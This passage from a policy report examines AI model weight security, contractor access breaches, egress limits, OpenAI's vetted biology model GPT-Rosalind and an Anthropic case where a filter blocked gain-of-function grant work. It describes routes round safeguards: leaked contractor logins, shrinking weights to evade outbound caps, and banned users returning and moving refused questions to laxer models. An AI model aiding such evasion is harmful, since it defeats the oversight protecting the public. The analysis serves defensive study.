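The risk of a breach grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 40 per cent with 50 organisations, 70 per cent with 120 and 78 per cent with 150. The 1 per cent is invented for illustration, but the numbers of organisations come from the programme's actual and proposed sizes. In April, Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. The White House objected, partly because it feared misuse and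 partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use. By June the programme had about 150 organisations.

The chances aren't independent, because organisations share suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, Mercor's breach began with a weakness in LiteLLM, an open-source tool from another developer. Mercor's data then helped the Discord group find Mythos, and a worker at yet another company supplied the access. Anthropic could have inspected all its direct partners and still missed the tool. Shared suppliers make a year without any breach somewhat more likely than calculated, but a single breach may affect many organisations at once.

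Government use of a model involves additional companies, each of which needs some staff with privileged access. The Pentagon reached Claude Gov through partner firms, and an agency that uses a government cloud also relies on the cloud's operator and on whoever connects the model to its tools. An agency account would also be more valuable to an attacker than the contractor's was, because the model would refuse fewer requests and the account would contain past questions that are secret.

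An agency can reduce this risk and still work with partners by giving contractors the same narrow, time-limited permissions that an agent should have and requiring a named person behind every account. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which also describes the outbound limits discussed below, recommends similar basic measures, including identity checks on privileged users and rapid revocation of access. These measures would have narrowed the Discord group's access and probably shortened it, although a worker determined to share his login could still have done so for a while.

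### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from the 2024 RAND study. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop.

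| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights and a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, measures to prevent or find copies that break the rules, security reviews of suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | At most 20 people able to copy the weights; two independent layers of defence |
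| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | A hardware limit on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND calls for several independent layers of defence because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, and could use them to get through any single layer. A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after every other layer had failed. The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but much less about the higher ones. Some thought that SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

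RAND did not design its second security level to stop insiders, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The third level requires any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, and it bars outside services from accessing the weights. Anthropic's contractor may or may not have met such a standard.

But the April breach is poor evidence about Anthropic's security level, because RAND's scale measures how well a developer protects its weights. The study expressly excludes misuse of a model through its normal interface. A company could protect its weights at SL4 and still lose control of an account at a contractor. When a developer tells an agency that it has reached a certain level, the agency still has to ask who can log in to the model.

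### What developers and officials have said since

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it called ASL-3. The company said these should stop most non-state attackers, but it excluded the most sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target it specifically. On RAND's scale, these protections are near SL3, though they don't cover part of the insider threat, and they fall clearly short of SL4.

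Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's security level SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL2 seems low for cyber models because it doesn't cover theft by insiders or states, and states have the most to gain from stealing a tool for breaking into networks.

About fifty experts from government, industry and universities gave a harsher assessment at a round table in Washington that July. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), reports their view that many AI laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or start-up than to that of an organisation guarding national secrets. The summary does not name the laboratories. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, paid for the event, and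 the judgment is more than a year old. But it is hard to dismiss as the opinion of outsiders, because the experts included people from industry.

The participants were especially unhappy that companies tend to discover intrusions late or hear of them from someone else. Anthropic's statement in April that it was investigating "a report" fits that pattern, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic first heard of the breach from Bloomberg. A few weeks earlier, Fortune had learned of Mythos through details that Anthropic left in a publicly accessible database.

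*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that companies alone cannot stop states from stealing their models because they lack the government's intelligence and legal powers. It proposes that intelligence agencies warn developers about planned attacks and that one federal agency take charge of helping them. It gives priority to unreleased models because a rival would gain most from stealing those. Government agencies that receive models early therefore hold the most attractive targets and need protection at least as good as the developer's.

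*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's outline of the top security level into detailed requirements, but it does not show that any data centre meets them. RAND offered its levels as a guide and warned against treating them as a compliance regime. A developer that announces a level is therefore relying on its own assessment unless it lets an outside examiner check.

### Limiting the data that can leave

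One defence, egress limiting, restricts how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. It relies on the weights being much larger than the answers the model sends out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

A thief could copy one terabyte of model weights in about 2.8 hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the same copy would take 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. Guards would have that long to notice the theft, and the model would be old by the time the thief had all of it.

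RAND suggests a stricter limit for SL4, capping all the data that leaves in a year at a fraction of the weights' size, such as 5 per cent. For the one-terabyte model, this means 50 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. The cap has to be in the hardware, for instance in cables that can't carry more, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a limit set there.

Such a cap suits an agency with a fixed staff much better than a company that sells to the public, because total output grows with the number of users. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 137 megabytes a day, or roughly 23 million words of plain English, which would allow a thousand analysts more than 20,000 words each per day. But a public service with a hundred million users, each receiving 1,000 words a day, would send out about 600 gigabytes daily, more than half the size of the weights. This difference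 may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the idea, with some calling it extremely useful and others both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary text compresses far more than weights do, so a defender can compress the model's answers and set a lower cap on outgoing data. It also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model would send it short questions, receive only very short answers, and write the full text for the user.

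*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that Anthropic already limits outbound data. When the company announced the limits in May 2025, it called them preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time until it would be very hard to finish stealing the weights before being detected.

The arithmetic holds only if the limit covers every connection at every place that holds the weights, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) stresses, so one forgotten backup with a fast line defeats it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds that the model must be much larger than the answers its users need, and calls for other controls where it is not. A small model built for one scientific task might fail that test. Preliminary work cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that thieves could also shrink the weights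 first, and a copy a tenth of the size would take 100 days to transfer out instead of 1,000. For these reasons, the SL5 standard treats the limit as a last barrier and also calls for traffic monitoring.

Even a perfect outbound limit would not have stopped the Discord group, whose websites took up a negligible amount of data. It also would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. An agency's most damaging secrets are often too small for the limit to protect. For example, a list of unrepaired flaws in a country's power stations would fit in one short email. An intruder could also still tamper with the model, because the limit does not restrict inbound data.

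### Whether an isolated government network is safer

RAND concluded that the products and practices then available could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its fifth security level would therefore keep weights, except for copies in active use, on a completely isolated network with the same protection as top-secret intelligence. Some government agencies already have the buildings, guards and vetted staff this requires. They also do not need to serve the public, which is the main reason a company has to keep its model online. An agency could put the weights and its analysts on the same closed network and let almost no data leave it.

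Isolating a network makes theft harder but does not rule it out. RAND includes attacks on isolated networks among its 38 methods, and names US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. In 2008 a worm reached classified American military networks from a portable drive. The red-team test with Mythos that Constantin reported also found weaknesses in classified systems. Employees can also steal from isolated networks.

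Fixes also take longer to install on an isolated network, because staff must fetch each one, check it, carry it across and test it. RAND's third security level (SL3) gives operators seven days to install critical fixes on working systems. Every delivery could bring in something harmful, and attackers can study the published fix during the delay. The delay is still less dangerous than it would be on an open network, because an attacker has to get inside before using the flaw. RAND seems to accept slower repairs, since SL5 would forbid staff to connect an outside device even to fix a critical fault.

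A more serious objection is that installing the weights on an agency's own machines gives a thief a second copy to target, since the developer normally keeps its own. If the developer's copy has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year and the agency's much safer copy has a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is stolen is almost 6 per cent. However well the agency guards its copy, it can't bring the total below the developer's 5 per cent. The argument changes if the agency has retrained its copy to remove refusals. That version may exist nowhere else and would be more useful to a thief than the ordinary one, so it ought to be kept on the most isolated network available.

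The developer also can no longer monitor the model for misuse or for signs that somebody is gradually copying the weights. An agency can do this work itself if it has enough staff. For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the organisation, whichever is larger, including somebody with direct experience of state hackers.

Isolation is therefore a good way to protect an agency's secret questions and any special version of the model it has made, but it is a poor reason to make another copy of a model the agency could use safely through a service. The NSA can easily staff a security team of the size RAND suggests, and its questions are often secret enough to justify the extra copy. A biology laboratory with a few hundred scientists would have to hire most of that team, and might get better protection from a hosted model with narrow permissions for each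 account and a log that its own managers read.

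## OpenAI's biology model in US biodefence laboratories

OpenAI supplies GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, as a hosted service with separate permissions for each user, so a small laboratory does not have to secure a copy of the weights. OpenAI has offered the model to government laboratories that prepare for epidemics and biological attacks since May 2026. GPT-Rosalind refuses far fewer biology questions than OpenAI's public models, so its safety depends mostly on which organisations OpenAI approves and how well they supervise their scientists.

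### The two tracks of Rosalind Biodefense

GPT‑Rosalind's first customers, in April 2026, were approved organisations in the United States, including the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). On 29 May, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors outside developers, and also opened the model to federal agencies, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*.

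Developers on the first track use the model for free to build tools for tasks such as forecasting outbreaks or detecting them early. Universities, non-profits, small and mid-sized companies and government-affiliated teams can apply, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Applicants must explain what they will build and how they will work responsibly, and OpenAI gives priority to teams with a clear plan for sharing their results. Sharing makes sense for an outbreak forecast, but much less for a study of how a new pathogen might evade a vaccine. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can turn down dangerous ones.

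In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offered access to "select" US agencies and allied partners with approved missions in public health or biodefence, whereas developers can apply from anywhere in the world. OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, limits government users to bounded projects and requires experts to review the scientific results. A footnote excludes designing, planning or carrying out dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for instance by helping it spread.

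Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear-weapons laboratory in California that also has a biodefence programme, combines AI with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to design and evaluate medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines. Shankar Sundaram, who directs its Bioresilience Incubator, said his staff were examining how AI could help them interpret data and choose stronger candidates. He mentioned "advanced AI tools" from the collaboration with OpenAI but did not name GPT-Rosalind, so his statement is weak evidence of how much the laboratory uses that model.

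In May, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research centre in Maryland that works largely for the Pentagon, was still only planning to use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI said the laboratory intended to build the model into a system for screening altered enzymes, and that the results would be used for treatments, countermeasures and "emerging biothreat characterization". The last phrase is OpenAI's, and the laboratory may be planning something quite modest.

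### Where the weights are

OpenAI's work with the weapons laboratories began before GPT-Rosalind. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos began evaluating how well GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, could help people carry out tasks in a real laboratory by watching and talking to them. More recently, the two have explored how AI could redesign proteins and catalysts. A copy of o3's weights is on Venado, a classified government supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with Livermore and Sandia.

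GPT-Rosalind seems to work differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, institutions reach it through ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's agent software Codex, or an interface that connects their own programs to OpenAI's service. All three are hosted services, so institutions don't receive the model's weights. OpenAI has not announced a version that runs on a laboratory's own computers. But it said in June that how it reviews possible misuse depends on how a customer's version is set up and what information reaches OpenAI, so it could see less under some arrangements.

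Livermore's scientists can ask GPT-Rosalind about biology on a service that OpenAI monitors, or they can use an older general-purpose model on a classified network. A scientist with a secret question about a pathogen can hardly send it to a commercial service, so she would presumably take it to Venado, where the controls that OpenAI describes for GPT-Rosalind may not apply. OpenAI's published safeguards are therefore mostly relevant to the laboratories' less secret work.

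### How OpenAI vets its customers

An organisation that wants GPT-Rosalind must show that its research is legitimate and benefits the public. In *Request access*, OpenAI also asks for a named person responsible for safety, channels for reporting misconduct, and controls against insider threats. The person who submits the form must pass a check of their government-issued ID. For organisations outside government, OpenAI verifies the business and screens it for legal compliance.

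It doesn't list those two extra checks for government applicants, which is reasonable because a laboratory like Livermore is already known to exist. Deciding which of a laboratory's employees should have the model, and for what, is harder. OpenAI leaves the choice of users to the customer, who must limit access to people with a legitimate need and remove them when that need ends. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a contract for its ordinary models, requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. This rule is useful, but only if the laboratory notices the misuse.

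OpenAI relies heavily on vetting because the model itself has fewer safeguards. The company made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the June version, by training its general model GPT-5.5 further on life-science data and teaching it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the company's access rules the "primary safeguard". The model still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI chose not to run the automatic monitors that can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it. The company looks for signs of misuse and can then restrict or revoke access, though this doesn't take back answers a scientist has already read. Claude Gov has less outside supervision than this.

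Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported from OpenAI's documentation that the newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. OpenAI added no training for it. The two products differ in how much they will answer and who may use them. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions, Astra 29.2 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 1.8 per cent. A laboratory that moves from GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to the new version therefore gets a more capable model that refuses somewhat more of these questions.

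GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra have the same weights, so anyone who stole Astra's would also have the biology model, and OpenAI's list of approved laboratories would not stop them. OpenAI also treats both models as having reached Critical, the highest level of its risk scale, in cybersecurity. A virologist's stolen password could therefore be very useful to someone planning cyberattacks, depending on which cyber refusals OpenAI has kept.

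### Why threat characterisation is the most sensitive use

Characterising a biological threat means finding out how ill a pathogen makes people, how it spreads, and whether existing vaccines, drugs and tests still work against it. Most of the other uses that OpenAI lists produce something protective, such as an outbreak forecast or a design for a better mask, and the theft of either would do the public little harm. But a finished threat assessment describes which pathogens would defeat which defences, and an attacker could use it as it stands.

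Biodefence research is easiest to justify when the pathogen already exists in nature and doctors are seeing patients. Studying a threat that nobody has yet encountered is harder to justify, because scientists have to imagine it in some detail and may want to make it to check their predictions. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax, which Russian scientists had described, to learn whether the American vaccine worked against it. The purpose was defensive, but the plan required the United States to make a more dangerous anthrax. Whether the Biological Weapons Convention allows such work depends largely on its purpose, and other governments had to rely on the United States' account of that purpose.

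With a capable model, a team that could once consider a few possible changes to a virus might consider thousands in a week. Defenders would learn sooner where their vaccines are weak, but they would also create a much longer list of weaknesses, which might never have existed if the work had remained slow.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists in its contents a safety test called a coronavirus cell-entry screen, which is not in the list for version 5.5. Judging by the name, the test concerns how well coronaviruses get into cells, which a biodefence laboratory would also want to know.

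### What is known about how much models help

The most direct measurement comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

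The trial had so few successes that it could have produced the same result even if AI had nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing, or had cut it sharply. It also used models from mid-2025, several generations behind GPT-Rosalind-6. Still, almost everyone in both groups failed, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot of that period could turn an untrained person into a competent virologist within weeks.

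How much a model helps novices is a poor guide to how much it would help the staff of a state laboratory. Novices fail partly because they have never handled cells or kept a sample sterile, and advice alone can't give them those skills. Livermore's scientists learned them years ago. Their work is more likely to stall because they have a thousand candidate molecules and time to test only fifty. A model that ranks the candidates well could save them months, though the same ranking would be useless to a novice who can't make any of them. But experts may already know most of what a model tells them. Measuring the effect would take a trial in which experienced scientists do their usual work with and without the model.

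Tests of the models themselves come somewhat closer to expert work. OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics gave GPT-Rosalind unpublished RNA sequences and compared its answers with 57 earlier scores from human specialists. The model's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at producing new sequences. Using the best of ten attempts overstates the model's relative performance unless the specialists had as many tries. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the models bound to five different targets. Binding is often an early step in developing a drug, and many more steps follow. Both results come from OpenAI, which sells the models.

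Specialised training does not necessarily make a model better at dangerous tasks. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 on a test of practical laboratory work, by 63.2 per cent to 55.8, but did worse at troubleshooting virology experiments because OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology. It also did much worse than a free, fairly simple program at one DNA-design task.

GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3 per cent of the biological-risk questions correctly, against 63.3 per cent for Astra. The two models have the same weights, and their refusal rates differed by more than their scores, so Astra's lower score is probably due to refusals rather than less knowledge. To estimate what a model could answer if it did not refuse, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85 per cent on this measure, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a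 sign of High capability.

OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology, one level below Critical on its scale. High refers to models that could help novices make known threats, while Critical refers to models that could help experts make new and highly dangerous ones. OpenAI therefore does not think the model has reached the level that would matter most in a laboratory full of experts. It based that judgement on tests of particular skills, and cautions that the tests do not fully measure a model's capacity to do biological harm.

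In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 and concluded that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although the company did not think it had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A national laboratory has the money, equipment and trained staff that make an attacker well-resourced. If Anthropic is right, a model of similar ability should also help biodefence scientists considerably, including any dishonest ones.

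### Controls on the model and on the pathogen

The US government regulates laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins it lists as most dangerous. Those rules are a useful comparison for the security of GPT-Rosalind, because the same scientist may work with a listed bacterium and also ask the model about it.

| | GPT-Rosalind | Select agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | OpenAI approves the organisation, which chooses its users | The government registers the laboratory, and the FBI screens each person |
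| Purpose | The contract limits use to approved projects | Registration covers particular agents and work; some experiments need special approval |
| Records | Questions and answers, if OpenAI or the laboratory keeps them | Inventories of stored samples and records of who had access |
| Review | Qualified staff check results before they inform experiments or publications | Committees review experiments, and government inspectors visit |
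| Penalty | OpenAI can restrict or revoke access | The government can withdraw registration and prosecute |

The biggest difference is that the law requires a check on each person who handles a select agent, while OpenAI relies on the organisation to choose who uses the model. This may matter little at a national laboratory, where many scientists already hold security clearances. It matters more at a university group or a small company on the developer track, where the person using the model may never have had a background check.

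Records of the model's use could be much better than records of pathogen stocks. An inventory can show that no vial is missing even if someone has grown a new culture from a drop of one of them, whereas a server can record every question a scientist asks and every answer she receives. Somebody who understands the project still has to read enough of that record to notice when the questions drift away from it. OpenAI says that approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically enable zero data retention, a separate arrangement under which it would not keep a customer's queries. If a laboratory had that arrangement, its own log would be the only one available after an incident.

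A review committee normally sees a written proposal for an experiment after the scientist has decided what she wants to make. It does not see the weeks of conversation in which she and the model worked out the idea. OpenAI requires customers to have a qualified person check results before they inform an experiment, a publication or an important decision. This helps with errors, but it does not prevent harm that comes from knowing the answer, because the scientist has already seen it and the reviewer then learns it too.

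### Whether the July 2026 research policy applies

On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved new rules for dangerous biology research, replacing those of 2024, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from ASPR, the federal preparedness agency. The policy itself, which has the same title (U.S. Government, 2026), prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Its definition covers research that could seriously harm society and lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread, or resistant to vaccines and treatments.

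Work that only might lead to one of these outcomes can go ahead after review. The scientist and a committee of at least five experts at her institution assess the risks and benefits. An independent national board then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. If the research later turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

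The policy mostly exempts research done purely on a computer. It does not prohibit such research, even when scientists design new forms of a biological agent, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the computer designed. For example, a scientist with a federal grant may ask a model which changes would let a virus escape a vaccine, but a proposal to make that virus would be prohibited or at least reviewed.

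OpenAI's conditions are stricter than the government's on this point. They forbid designing or planning dangerous gain-of-function research, so a researcher would probably not be allowed to work out such an experiment with GPT-Rosalind even if she never meant to carry it out. As in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a supplier forbids something the law allows. But OpenAI takes its definition of such research from the president's executive order on biological research, or whatever replaces it, so its limit changes whenever the government revises that definition.

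There is a decent argument for the exemption. The calculations that reveal how a virus might escape a vaccine also help scientists design a better one, and no committee could review every run of a program. But the exemption also means scientists can accumulate a long list of dangerous designs without outside review. The policy orders a group of federal agencies to monitor AI and computational biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that this falls short of banning AI in hazardous projects.

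It is less clear whether the rules cover classified programmes. They apply to every federal agency that conducts, funds or supports life-science research, and the list of those who must comply contains no exception for secret work. The policy also includes a faster review for research that is "critical to national security", which suggests that the government expected some defence projects to come before the national board. On this reading, a classified experiment would need review like any other.

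In practice, outsiders could not tell whether it had received one. The board will publish a yearly report on its recommendations but leave out anything that might compromise national security. The penalties also suit universities better than an agency's own laboratory, because the government is unlikely to cut off its main biodefence centre for five years. Each agency has 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write its own instructions for applying the policy. (A trade magazine reported that the policy takes effect in mid-November 2026.) Until those instructions and the new reviews are in place, an earlier suspension of potentially dangerous work continues.

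*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that infectious-disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Laboratories that can't make a worrying variant will have more reason to use a model to predict how it would behave. They would not be allowed to test those predictions, and might spend years preparing for a variant that the model was wrong about.

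### The case for giving defenders special access

OpenAI argues that other people will get similar abilities sooner or later, so it is better to let defenders use them first. A head start matters a lot in biology because defences take so long to build. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international foundation that has access to GPT-Rosalind, wants vaccines to be ready within 100 days of a new threat, but even that would be far too late for the first people infected. With a year's lead, government scientists could improve tests, stockpile better drugs and find the gaps in their plans, and those gains would last after attackers caught up.

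Claude's refusals could also have led to deaths if they had delayed the CDC's work during an epidemic. Many biodefence scientists already have dangerous samples and know how to use them, so one could argue that a model adds little to a risk the state has accepted for decades.

This last argument also gives a reason for concern, because a hostile novice mostly can't act on a good answer, while an expert with a secure laboratory can. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Vetted access gives the model to people who are much less likely than the public to misuse it but much more able to do so successfully. Nobody has measured whether the lower likelihood of misuse outweighs the greater ability, and the published tests of GPT-Rosalind were not designed to measure this.

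A second objection starts from a line in OpenAI's own plan, "Biology is physical". A vaccine designed in a day still has to pass trials and be manufactured before it protects anyone. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory work, but not a regulator's approval or a hundred million doses. Where design is the slow step, a model may therefore save an attacker a larger share of the work than it saves a defender. This is a strong objection to using models to invent threats, but a weak one to using them for early warning, because a better forecast can be useful the same day.

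Special access is therefore easiest to justify for outbreak detection, diagnostics and the development of treatments, and hardest for threat characterisation. OpenAI has two access tiers that a laboratory could use to separate these kinds of work. The Discovery tier, for everyday work such as reading papers and analysing data, uses GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for advanced work and includes the newest model, and organisations need further approval to use this tier. A biodefence laboratory could give most of its scientists access to Discovery and limit Research to named people on a particular project. It could also require its review committee to approve any threat characterisation before anyone asks the model about it, rather than waiting until just before the first experiment.

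That division would be awkward at the Applied Physics Laboratory, which wants to use one screening system for treatments, countermeasures and threat characterisation. The same calculation about an altered enzyme could be part of any of the three. Even if a committee approved the project, someone would still have to read the logs to know which kind of work the scientists were doing.

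## Virus research with Claude linked to a military institute

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automatic filters stopped Claude from helping with a scientist's grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain that can last for months. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute outside the United States. Anthropic had to assess the purpose of the research but never established what it was.

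### The blocked application and the ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse found between December 2025 and August 2026, is the only first-hand account. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The filter had already blocked every exchange about the application, but the company investigated further because it was worried about the subject and the military link.

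Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to the platform and informed other AI developers and government authorities. The operator returned within days and later sent biology questions to models that refuse fewer requests. Over the following weeks, Claude helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research. Anthropic learned more about the project from these than it had before the ban, and inferred that the scientists were already doing the work and not just seeking money for it.

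Claude's known contribution was small, since it refused the application and later helped with the writing. Anthropic has not said which other model received the questions Claude refused, or whether that model answered them.

Anthropic also has not named the scientists, the institute or the country. It says that naming them could endanger them, and that it is not claiming they intended harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

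Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, went much further, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may have seen details that Anthropic withheld, but he cited none. The published evidence supports the more cautious judgement of Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

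### Why the request does not settle the purpose

A vaccine project and a weapons project may use the same papers and equipment. They may not differ until long after the grant application, when one team starts work on a vaccine and the other on a way to spread the disease.

In another of the report's five biology cases, a customer of a different reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but Anthropic acknowledges that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the trait in question. A developer that judges only the text will tend to favour applicants who describe their work in reassuring terms.

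A filter can block whatever would be most dangerous in the wrong hands, regardless of who asks or why. This is roughly what happened to the chikungunya application. The rule is sensible for a short list of extreme risks, but it also blocks honest vaccine scientists, and it blocks more of them as the list grows. In two other cases, involving venoms and toxins, Anthropic's filter let most of the work proceed by design, because the same compounds might become painkillers or poisons.

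Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most capable biology models only to users it has vetted. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it had already set up such a programme with the US government for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. But if the text of a request can't reveal its purpose, a developer has to consider who sent it.

### Affiliation, concealment and patterns over time

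A military employer is the most obvious warning sign, and it counted against the chikungunya team. Koblentz pointed out that armies have good reason to study infectious diseases, because their troops catch them, and that the US military does so too. The US Army spent years developing a chikungunya vaccine. A developer that treats every military virologist as a suspect will mostly flag people doing ordinary medical research, especially in countries where the armed forces run many of the best laboratories.

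A civilian employer is also no guarantee that research is peaceful. The Soviet Union ran much of its germ-weapons programme through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, according to Anthropic, which draws on the account of Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992. If a developer had asked those scientists what their work was for, most would have answered honestly but incorrectly.

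Concealment seems more damning, but anyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic blocks it has to hide something, whether or not the work concerns weapons. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of gain-of-function research, complains that commentators ignored the concealment, and argues in *Anthropic Park 2* that conscientious researchers doing basic research don't usually hide their identity. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European colleagues.

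The fact that a research team hid its location is weak evidence that it serves a weapons programme. In 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If one of the 35 served a weapons programme, and all of them hid their location because they had no other way to use Claude, finding that a team had hidden its location would still leave only a 1 in 35 chance that it was the one serving the programme.

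Hiding the subject of the research is better evidence than hiding a location, because a regional block doesn't explain it. In one of the toxin cases, a researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports for a national research programme. Unlike a hidden location alone, this is a reason to ask more questions, although it could have innocent explanations, such as secrecy rules or fear that a competitor will publish first.

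A developer can also look at how requests change over weeks. A scientist who begins with vaccine design and drifts towards defeating existing vaccines would worry a reviewer who read the whole record, even if each question seemed harmless. But the reviewer may be mistaking several people's work for one plan. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A reviewer looking for a sinister pattern in those messages could probably find one, even if it combined questions from different customers.

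The record is incomplete because scientists use several models and do most of their thinking elsewhere. Koblentz would want to know what a researcher has published, who funds the institution and what connections it has, and whether other evidence pointed to an active weapons programme in that country. An intelligence agency can look for all of this information, but a developer usually has only some of it.

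Anthropic could act without this information because the users were already breaking its rules by connecting from countries it does not serve. It would not have that reason to act if the same request came from an authorised American laboratory studying biological threats. Anthropic would then have to trust the laboratory's word or judge the science itself. Kristian Andersen, an evolutionary biologist, considers the disclosed work basic research. In remarks to Science that Wain-Hobson relays, he objects that companies can decide a line of research is dangerous and "just shut it down".

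### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

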